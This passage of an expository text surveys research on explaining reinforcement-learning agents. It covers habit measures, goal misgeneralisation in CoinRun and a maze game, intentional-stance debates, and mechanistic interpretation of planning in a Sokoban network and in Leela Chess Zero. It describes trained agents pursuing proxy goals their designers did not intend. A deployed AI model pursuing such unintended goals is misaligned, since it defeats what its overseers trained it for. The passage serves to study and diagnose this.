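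Labels would have made the reward summaries much more useful. Bars marked "dots" and "ghosts" would have revealed what the program was trained to do, but only because the designers had written the goal into the labels. An engineer who already has the reward function learns little about the goal from such labels, but can still use them to see which rewards mattered in a particular choice.

People's ratings of how easy the goals were to identify, and of how well they understood an explanation, did not correlate with their accuracy, so they were also poor judges of how much the explanations had helped them. This makes it hard to conclude that an explanation works because people like it. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) reports that participants in two surveys preferred explanations about the future, but the accuracy scores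 are better evidence that such explanations work.

### Explaining a habit

A count by Rachum and colleagues showed that few researchers have studied how to explain a program's goal. Most papers explain either single actions, as reward decomposition does, or whole policies. Another 11 explain single episodes, for instance by identifying the moments that decided the outcome. None of these categories fits a question about a habit, such as why a car keeps driving too close to the one in front. An explanation of a single action is too narrow, and an explanation of the whole policy also covers everything else the car does.

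Rachum and colleagues propose writing the habit as a number, $m(\pi)$, which is larger the more strongly a policy $\pi$ shows it. For driving too close, they take a set of situations in which another car is close ahead, and average the probability that the program does *not* slow down:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\left[\,1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\,\right]$$

$D$ is the set of situations and $o$ is what the program observes in each. If it slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such situations, $m$ is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4. The question "Why does it drive too close?" then becomes "Why is $m$ as high as 0.4?"

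A measure of the program's behavior can include a foil, the alternative used for comparison. If the question is why a program overtakes rather than stays in its lane, one can subtract the probability of staying from the probability of overtaking. In Anderson and colleagues' study, fifteen participants noticed that the program behaved differently when its tank was nearly destroyed. Subtraction could make this observation more precise. Suppose that the program attacks the strongest enemy in 8 of 10 situations with low health, but in only 3 of 10 otherwise identical situations with full health. The measure would then be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and an explanation would have to account for that difference.

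Rachum and colleagues give a fuller example with a program that drives on a simulated highway. At each step it earns up to 0.4 points for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, and it loses 1 point for a collision. In training it first learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, but later it sped up and crashed more often. The researchers' informal explanation is that the extra points for speed outweighed the losses from collisions. This explanation is a simple reward decomposition. So that a method could explain the crashes, they chose six situations in which turning or accelerating had led to a collision and averaged the probabilities of those actions.

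They describe how researchers could adapt three existing methods to explain the resulting number, but they do not implement any of them. The first would look for training experiences whose updates raised or lowered $m$. The second would use Shapley values to divide $m$ among the program's inputs, and the third would search for the smallest change in the policy that brings $m$ to a chosen level. The first comes closest to explaining how a habit arose, but it measures only the immediate effect of an experience. It would miss a case where one update led the program into new situations and it learned the habit there.

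In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) describe a related experiment on simulated robots that must balance two objectives, such as speed and saving energy. They group similar stretches of movement, train new programs to imitate the original with one group left out, and measure how the rewards change. This can show how much long leaps contribute to speed and how much energy they use. It doesn't show how the original program came to leap, the kind of question an explanation of $m$ would have to answer.

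The choice of situations can also make $m$ misleading. Rachum and colleagues describe a measure of overtaking that uses only situations where the car ahead is 20 metres away. A program that overtakes just as often, but waits until the gap is 10 metres, would get a low score.

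## The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin

In the highway example, the reward function plausibly explained the crashes, because speed added more reward than collisions took away. For other programs, the reward function suggests the wrong explanation. In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else adds or subtracts points. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program generally ran past it to the end of the level.

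They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The program keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for a goal its designers did not intend. The CoinRun agent still jumped and dodged competently. Falling into the first pit would have been a different kind of failure, a loss of skill.

### What moving the coin showed

The program was an actor-critic trained with PPO. It took the current screen as input and had no memory of earlier ones. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not memorise a route. Touching the coin ended the level. For the test, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random spot the character could reach.

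Counting collected coins is a poor way to tell whether a program seeks them, because a character that runs right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its program got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple rule that picked at random among three rightward moves. The paper suggests that the trained program may have done slightly better because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the program's character kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the character.

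Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, between their program and one unaffected by the coin. Their program missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have weakly influenced its behavior.

They also trained programs on levels where the coin's position sometimes varied. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins, and more variation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the program go for coins anywhere.

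A similar error was harder to correct in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained a program, shown as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was moved elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the program kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

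### Coin, wall or simply right

"To get the coin" and "to reach the right-hand end" fit the training behaviour equally well, because the program did both at the same moment in every level it completed. Watching more such levels would not show which explanation is right. Looking up the reward function could resolve a similar ambiguity in the van example. Here, looking it up would suggest "to get the coin", but the test is evidence against that explanation.

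There was a third candidate. The level ended at a tall wall, and the program might have been heading for that. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall:

| If the program aims to... | Coin moved | End wall made passable |
|---|---|---|
| get the coin | it goes to the coin | it goes to the coin |
| reach the wall | it passes the coin | it stops at the wall or comes back |
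| move right | it passes the coin | it goes through and keeps going |
| *What it did* | *usually passed the coin* | *went through, 114 times out of 114* |

They then tested the critic separately on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference. In a typical run with the passable wall, the estimate peaked just before the character reached the wall, but the actor kept the character moving.

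So the critic had learned to predict reward near the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. The value-based answer, that the program did whatever its critic valued most, is false here, because the program would then have stayed at the wall. Saliency maps of the critic highlighted the wall at least as strongly as the coin. From the maps alone, Langosco and colleagues concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

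It is less clear that moving right is a *goal*. To distinguish goals from routines, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an observed path would be if it came from an "agent", which pursues some goal, or from a "device", which follows a fixed rule for turning what it observes into moves. They tested this on made-up paths across a small grid. When a path led to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, the method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that it came from an agent. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was about 7%.

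The calculation is too large for a game like CoinRun, so they did not apply it there. If they had, the result might have been less clear than on the grid, where reaching the same square from different starting points takes different moves. In CoinRun, "press right, and jump if something is in the way" would describe much of what the program does.

### Looking for the coin and the cheese inside the network

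Other researchers had already examined the internals of a different CoinRun network. They found parts of one layer that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws, and traced how each affected the critic's estimate of success. In one case, the estimate briefly rose from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin.

To test their interpretation, the researchers edited the network to make it blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while the share it lost to enemies hardly changed. The original network lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible on the screen, so the edited network must have had another way of detecting them.

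This is good evidence for a how-explanation of particular jumps: the network detected a buzzsaw, and without that detection the character would have hit it more often. But as with the tunnel in Breakout, it doesn't show whether the program was steering towards the coin.

The maze program provides better evidence about steering. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a version trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The program reached the cheese in some of these mazes and not in others. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from the split to the cheese, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the program would reach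 the cheese. The program was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to get there around the walls.

Mini and colleagues then looked for activity in the network that represents the cheese's position. About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers followed the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze. The program's most probable move where the routes split changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

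They could also redirect the mouse by setting a single number in one channel to a high value. This often made the mouse go towards the corresponding part of the maze, as if cheese were there. The method worked best for places near the usual route to the top right corner and failed for some others. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that the network also tracked the cheese in other ways.

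Unlike the CoinRun tests, these interventions support the claim that the network's record of where the cheese is helps produce the mouse's turn towards it. That record is therefore an operative reason in the same limited sense as the tank program's expected damage. Mini and colleagues go further and say that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. It could equally be described as having a single rule that weighs the nearness of the cheese against a tendency to head for the corner. The experiments don't decide between these descriptions, but both are more accurate than saying that the network wants the cheese.

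### Treating a program as if it wanted something

Some philosophers would say it is a mistake to look for the goal inside the network. Dennett's *intentional stance* is a way of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises the method. One works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett contrasts this with predicting from the laws of physics (the *physical stance*) and from what the parts are designed to do (the *design stance*). On his view, if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour well, the system has those beliefs and desires, and there is no further question about whether it "really" has them.

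Dennett recommends treating chess computers, his favourite examples, as "rational agents who want to win". Tracing the electrical currents in the machine would predict its next move more exactly but would take far too long. Someone who knows chess can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect the computer to play one of the top few.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that explanations by beliefs and desires are often enough to judge whether an automated decision was justified. People accept such explanations from one another without examining anyone's brain. For example, a council might explain a ban on tall buildings by saying that it wants to protect the local parks and believes the ban will do so. This explanation is short enough to understand, and anyone can check it by using it to predict what the council will do next. Zerilli sees no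 reason to demand more for a neural network, which is at least as opaque as a brain.

Zerilli's argument mainly concerns programs trained on labelled examples, such as those that score a prisoner's risk of reoffending. He concedes that the goals of such programs are rather trivial and that their beliefs are what need explaining. With CoinRun, by contrast, the goal is in doubt. Zerilli also requires that the reasons we cite would let us predict the same outcome if events were replayed. Replaying the training levels would confirm "it wants the coin" and "it wants to get to the right-hand end" equally well. He accepts that a deeper explanation is needed when an ascription doesn't predict reliably, as happens with "it wants the coin" once the coin is moved.

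A defender of the first ascription could change the belief and say that the program wants the coin but believes coins are always at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues mention that a program might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. This belief explains why the program runs past the coin as well as a desire to go right does. But a program that wanted the coin would have some reason to turn back after reaching the end and finding no coin, and the one in *CoinRun* kept jumping at the wall. Still, the program had no memory, so it could not learn from a failed search, and a defender could adjust the belief again.

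Rohin Shah, who also worked on *Goal Misgeneralization*, raised a more general objection in a comment on jbkjr's summary. The intentional stance may predict a program well in every situation anyone has observed, but Shah says that expecting it to do so in a new situation requires something else, such as details of the mechanism or knowledge of what kinds of behaviour training tends to produce. jbkjr replied that one could require the ascribed beliefs and desires to work in new situations too, but agreed that finding ones that do would take these further assumptions.

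*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behaviour nor probes of a network can objectively measure whether a system is directed at a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is more optimistic and combines the two kinds of evidence. For CoinRun, we can set aside much of this disagreement, because whether the character will turn back for the coin is an objective question however we define "goal".

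### Did the program intend to get the coin?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using a foil, an alternative action to compare with the one the agent took. In the simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not watering them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

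For the CoinRun program, the natural foil is standing still. Take a training level in which running right brings the character to the coin and the end together, and suppose that standing still were guaranteed to bring the coin as well. Whether it would then be just as good depends on what counts as good for the program:

| What is good for the program | Running right | Standing still | Standing still, coin guaranteed |
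|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for getting the coin | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 for reaching the end | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The program intended to get the coin according to the first row, but not according to the second. So we cannot use the definition to find out which goal the program has if we must already know the goal to apply it.

Ward and colleagues avoid this with a second definition based on behaviour: an outcome was part of what the agent intended if the agent acts differently when that outcome is fixed in advance. They prove that the two definitions agree when the agent always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Under the second definition, they say, the standard CoinRun program did not intend to get the coin, because it keeps heading for the end of the level even with the coin directly in front of it. They say the program trained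 with coins in varied places did intend to get the coin, because it changes course for one nearby.

The verdicts are sensible, but the test differs a little from the definition because putting a coin close by makes it easy to get without guaranteeing it. If the designers really guaranteed the reward, by awarding 10 points whatever the character did, neither finished program would act differently, because neither can see the points. The test works only with changes that appear on the screen in a form the network can recognise. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the observer and the program share the same picture of what causes what, and that a full test would also have to check combinations of outcomes, which was not feasible.

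The same test casts doubt on "to reach the right-hand end", because with the passable wall, the character reached the end and kept running. That leaves "to move right", which hardly does more than describe the action. One could test even that by putting the character on a conveyor belt that carries it right. If it stopped running, moving right would look like something it was trying to bring about, whereas if it kept running, "habit" would be the better word.

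A habit might still count as intentional. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that programs that react without planning can have intentions, much as people often act intentionally without deliberating. They cite a legal definition under which someone intends to cause a result if they want it, believe their action might cause it, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require a plan, but it does require a desire, and CoinRun shows that we can't infer the desire from the reward function alone.

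### What training reinforced

We can explain why the program runs right without attributing desires to it. Nearly all the routes that reached the coin went right, so training reinforced running right.

A thought experiment shows how little the designers' purpose adds to this. Suppose a second team trains a copy of the program with the same starting numbers and the same random draws, but gives the 10 points for reaching the right-hand end instead of for touching the coin. In every training level, both teams give the same points at the same step, so every correction to the two networks is the same and the networks end up identical. It would be absurd to say that one wants the coin and the other wants to reach the end. The reward changed the network during training, but it did not give the network a description of what the reward was for.

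The designers' reward function is still useful evidence about a program's goal, though any hypothesis it suggests has to be tested. A trained program usually does something that earned reward in training, and if even a few levels had the coin elsewhere, the two teams' networks would differ. A network might also learn to track reward itself if the screen shows signs of it, much as the Amidar program's play depended on the displayed score.

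"Training reinforced it" is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the network learned to move right rather than to approach the coin. Every successful run to the right also approached the coin, so training reinforced both. Langosco and colleagues expect programs to pick up substitutes for the intended goal that are easier to learn or that provide guidance more often. Moving right fits this well, because it provides guidance at every step, even when no coin is in sight.

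In another game from the same paper, a program learned to pursue something that was only a means to its reward. It earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it had already collected.

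A program's training history explains more when we can compare it with another program's. A program trained with 2% of its coins in random places mostly goes for the coin, while one trained with no randomly placed coins runs past it. The random coins satisfy Lipton's Difference Condition.

The difference in reward was tiny. Suppose an agent that always runs right misses 44.5% of randomly placed coins, as the random rightward rule did in *CoinRun*, and otherwise always succeeds. If 2% of levels have randomly placed coins, the agent would miss the coin in 0.02 × 0.445, or about 0.9%, of all levels and lose less than 0.1 points out of 10 on average.

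Such a loss barely lowers a program's average return if it happens only in rare levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the program to minimise its worst expected *regret* instead. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the program gets. In a level where the program runs past the coin, the regret is the full 10 points, however rare such levels are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when a program approximately maximises its average return, but not when it approximately minimises its worst expected regret. In experiments on small grids, training methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training on varied levels, although they did not always find a policy that minimised the worst expected regret.

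Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict a program's goals from its training history. They trained programs to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the programs on a second object. Finally, they tested each program in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

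The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score and took the probability of choosing A over B to be

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

A lead of 1 point, for example, means a 73% chance. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object about 90% of the time for pairs left out of their calculation. Training had not required the programs to have consistent preferences between objects.

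The scores also depended consistently on training history. Programs gave more weight to shape than to colour, and values learned in the first stage persisted through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the value of that feature, so the new one could gain less. Brown and Young reproduce these patterns with a model that has only a few adjustable numbers and simulates the effects of training.

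A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose that an object's score is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, that training raises the goal's score to 4, and that the more noticeable feature gets more of the increase. Training on a red cross might give 3 to "cross" and 1 to "red". If the next goal is a red diamond, it already scores 1 for being red, so training adds only 3 more points, perhaps 2 to "diamond" and 1 to "red". The red diamond now scores 4, but the red cross scores 3 + 2 = 5. The program would choose the red cross 73% of the time, although its latest training was entirely on red diamonds. It would prefer the cross because of the first stage of training, and someone who knew only the current reward function would miss this explanation.

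Brown and Young's model also made good predictions for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit it. It is uncertain how far such rules extend beyond these mazes. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape.

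## A Sokoban agent whose plan was read from its network

Researchers studying a program that plays the puzzle game Sokoban found its upcoming moves represented inside its network, often dozens of moves ahead, and worked out much of how the network computes them. For the CoinRun program that ran past the coin, researchers had to infer the goal from its behaviour in altered levels. Few learned programs have been explained in as much detail as the Sokoban program, so it is a good test of whether explaining how a program computes its choice can also explain why it made that choice.

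A Sokoban level is a small warehouse seen from above. The player moves a character up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a target. The character can push a box by walking into it but cannot pull one. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels in this research have four boxes and four targets in an area of eight by eight squares. A program earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a fraction of a point for every step.

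Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a *recurrent* network, which carries internal activity from one move to the next. Their best all-round version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before every move, with each run called a tick. They gave the network no model of the game and no search procedure. It learned as an actor-critic, so the value-based answer is false here, as it was for the umbrella program with an actor.

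After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while a rival program that simulates possible futures with a learned model solved 84%. The share of harder levels the network solved rose by about 5% when Guez and colleagues made the character stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. They counted this as a sign of planning, but they deliberately judged planning by behaviour and did not look for a plan in the network. A large collection of rules of thumb might have produced the same results.

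### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan in a network of the same design. They say a program plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Their main tool was the *probe*, a small model trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity.

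In each layer, the network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. One probe used these numbers to predict the direction from which the character would next step onto the square. Another used them to predict the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had already worked out these moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained similar probes on their own copy of the network. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

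The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow tick by tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, several at a time, until they met. This resembles *bidirectional search*, a method that saves time by working from both ends of a problem. Some routes also disappeared. In one level, the first route took a box up through a corridor, but the character couldn't get below the box to push it. Over the next few steps, the arrows through the corridor vanished and a longer route replaced them.

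Another test used levels with a tempting mistake. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. If the network extends a route backward from the far end, it should take longer to detect the problem in longer corridors, and it did. With corridors of two squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. With corridors of 14 squares, it needed to stand still for three extra steps to solve that many.

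To test whether the program uses these routes to act, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the character could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 where one box could take a short or a long route. They changed the network's activity so that the probes would read "never" on the short route and the first move of the long one. The network had to fill in the rest of the long route. The program then solved the level by the longer path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, and by the longer box route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of the same size succeeded in at most about a third of cases. Every step loses points, so the edited program was choosing a lower-scoring route.

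These levels were specially built. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction for a single square, and the box then moved as intended 49% of the time. The figure rose to 83% when they counted an edit as successful if it could produce at least one alternative direction that did not obviously trap the box. The same kind of edit to the character's route worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the more generous count. A probe can therefore predict the character's steps well from activity that has little influence on them. Editing only one square may also have left the rest of the old route in place, which would explain part of the gap between the two studies.

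### Walking in circles

The program sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step in Taufeeque and colleagues' version of the game subtracts 0.1 points from the score. They propose that the program circles to give the network time to improve its plan before making a push that it cannot undo.

Several results support this. Most circles began within the first five steps of a level, and the plan improved about 60% faster during a circle than at comparable moments outside one. Making the character stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the program then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new versions that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These versions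 stood still more and circled less, and their total time on both stayed about the same.

This is a good explanation of why the program walked in a circle rather than push the box, but it does not cover every circle. Once a level has become unsolvable, there is nothing left to plan, yet the program still circles until time runs out.

### How the network builds a route

Probes show that a plan is present but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of that procedure in the network's weights. The three layers have 96 *channels* between them, each a grid with one number per square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 and could read many of them without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. They call 59 of the channels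 *path channels*: 20 for boxes, 10 for the character and 29 that combine directions. Another 8 mainly mark targets and other objects, and 8 pick out the next move. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 21.

In an invented example, a row of seven squares has a wall at the left end, a box on square 2 and a target on square 7, so the box has to leave squares 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to the right. The network first raises the "box right" number on square 2, where it detects the box, and on square 6, next to the target. *Plan-extension kernels*, which are small grids of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square, then spread "right" from a square to its neighbours in the same row. The first application fills squares 3 and 5, and the second fills square 4. This completes the route in two applications, whereas extending it from the box alone would have taken four.

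Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so routes tend to go straight while they can. Walls produce negative numbers. If a route runs into a wall, the same kernels carry these numbers back along the route and erase it, and another route can then take its place. If two directions compete on a square, each reduces the other until only the stronger remains. Separate long-term channels protect plans for later, for example when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

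The network then turns the box's route into a move. It copies the route into the character's channels, shifted by one square because the character has to stand behind the box. These channels also link the character's current position to the place where pushing starts. The last few channels pick out the first step.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the parts and observing what happened:

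| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase what the 59 path channels remember from the previous step | It solves 57.6% fewer levels |
| Do the same to the other 37 channels | It solves 10.5% fewer |
| Do the same to 37 path channels picked at random | It solves 41.3% fewer |
| Edit the box and character channels to call for a different move | It makes that move 88.1% of the time |
| Edit the channels that pick out the next move | It makes that move about 99% of the time |
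| Make the negative numbers at obstacles positive | The blocked route survives 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones |

Erasing 59 channels could do more damage than erasing 37 simply because there are more of them, so the third row shows the result for equal numbers. The path channels still mattered about four times as much. Using an automatic method, the researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks they had trained separately.

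The account still does not explain how the program decides when to leave one box and work on another, as it sometimes does to save steps. It also does not explain why a slight change in an obstacle's shape can make the program switch to a different plan.

### Why the character walks away from the box

Now suppose the character stands on square 3 of the invented row, just to the right of the box, and steps up. Someone watching might ask why it didn't push the box.

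From square 3, the character can only push the box left, onto square 1 and against the wall. The character could then never get behind the box to push it right, and the level would be lost if there were no target along that wall. To push the box towards square 7, the character first has to reach square 1 by going up, left, left and down. The step away from the box is the first of these moves.

Anyone who knows the rules could say this much, and it might only be a justification. The how-explanation adds that the network contains "box right" on squares 2 to 6 and a route for the character to square 1, and that these produce the step up. If researchers edited the network so that its plan pushed the box up instead of right, the character would need to get below the box, so the explanation predicts that its first step from square 3 would be down. If the step did change, the planned push to the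 right would be an operative reason for walking away. Nobody has tested this position, but the experiments with long and short box routes changed behaviour in the same way.

According to this answer, the agent moves to get behind the box so that it can push the box to the target. The network represents both purposes. The plan also shows which of two routes the program is going to take, which the delivery van's values could not show. Unlike the van's belief map, the plan helps to produce the choice.

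"It went up rather than left because left would have trapped the box" implies that the danger of trapping the box influenced the choice. The network may instead have completed the route to the right without ever giving a push to the left much weight. Taufeeque and colleagues' earlier edits provide some evidence that such dangers matter, because the edits often failed when they called for a push that would trap a box. To find out whether the danger influenced this move, researchers would have to trace whether the wall had weakened a route to the left. The box in front of the corridor is a clearer case because the foil was a route that the network had started to build, and researchers could watch it disappear.

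Tracing the mechanism can also show that a sensible explanation is wrong. The program usually takes the shorter of two routes because its network finishes building that route first, not because the route is shorter. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels keep track of a route's length. To test this, they placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because that route's activity was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. The program loses points for every step, which may explain why training favoured a procedure that usually finds short routes.

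It is less clear whether the program compares whole plans, as AlphaGo's search compares moves. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found no separate estimate of how good each plan was and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. Bush and colleagues consider the network to be evaluating plans when it replaces bad routes. The 2025 study found that the numbers in the path channels both store a route and determine whether it survives, which partly reconciles the two views. The program may therefore have chosen a route because the other one faded before it was complete, rather than because it judged the other one to be worse.

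### Can a mechanism answer "why"?

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study whole networks in this way, as biologists study an organism, by finding the working parts and learning through experiments how they act together. This approach is called *mechanistic interpretability*. Most methods instead explain a particular output to a particular user, which gives little help in predicting what the system will do in new situations. One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, an image-recognition network that mistook an apple for a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone". Researchers found units in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Highlighting the label would not have explained why the network relied on it instead of the fruit.

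The Sokoban work supports their argument. The final part of the network fits only the original board. With a small replacement for that part, the program could play on larger boards, but it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues saw that the numbers in the path channels faded as routes got longer. They multiplied the weights that maintain these numbers by 1.2, and the program solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25. They would probably not have found this repair from a list of the inputs that mattered for one move.

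Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question. They hold that a trained network's internal computation already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They set four criteria for such explanations. An explanation should be about the network itself (*model-level*), refer to things that exist in it (*ontic*), show how causes lead to the output (*causal-mechanistic*), and be open to refutation by evidence (*falsifiable*). An explanation is *faithful* if its intermediate steps, as well as its final answers, match the network's. "It picks the shortest route" predicts most of the Sokoban program's choices but is not faithful in this sense. "It picks the route that wins the competition between channels" is much more faithful.

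A complete account of how a program works does not always explain why it made its choice. For the umbrella program, such an account includes neither the wet evening nor any purpose. Arguably, an account of the finished program need not cover the wet evening, which belongs to the program's past, but the purpose would still be missing. In Sokoban, the mechanism reveals a purpose because the network happens to represent future pushes and use them.

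A complete mechanism can also contain too much detail to explain a choice. A printout of the Sokoban network's roughly 1.29 million weights would leave out nothing about its computation, but nobody could learn from it why the character stepped up. The explanation has to pick out the few facts that made the character step up rather than push left, and the foil, pushing left, determines which facts those are. A full mechanism isn't always necessary either. The explanation of walking in circles is convincing even though it rests on behaviour, retraining and the speed at which the plan improved, rather than on tracing what starts a circle.

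### A small game that suits its network

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording doubt that large trained networks have a compact description. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network stores what it has learned about them in millions of weights. They therefore think that such networks are much easier to understand through the code that produces them than through their trained weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise well. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and say that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true.

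Sokoban is a favourable case for the optimists. Its rules are short and apply equally to every square, so a few kernels can perform much of the computation everywhere on the board. There may be no such short description of how to recognise thousands of kinds of object. The network also keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so researchers can lay a channel over the board and read it like a map. The player sees the whole board, nothing depends on chance, and the boxes and targets are obvious places to begin and end a route. Since a wrong push can lose the level, training also rewards working out a route before moving.

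Other settings lack many of these advantages. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary results for a small version of Pac-Man. Other researchers have found look-ahead in a chess network. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other networks, or the same network trained on other games, may learn quite different procedures.

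## A chess network that finds the winning move and plays another

When researchers edited the plan inside the Sokoban network, the program usually followed the edited plan. A chess network, however, can contain a plan that doesn't decide its move. In thousands of puzzles, the network in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program built on a neural network, favours the winning move partway through its computation and then plays a different one. Its value estimates nearly always favour the winning move too, so it would be false to say that it chose the move with the highest estimated value.

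### Two outputs from one network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Like AlphaGo, Leela combines a network with a search. The network has 15 layers and represents each of the 64 squares with 768 numbers. Each layer updates these numbers, partly through *attention heads*, components that carry information from one square to another. After the last layer, the *policy head* turns the numbers into a probability for every legal move, and the *value head* turns them into the chances of a win, draw and loss.

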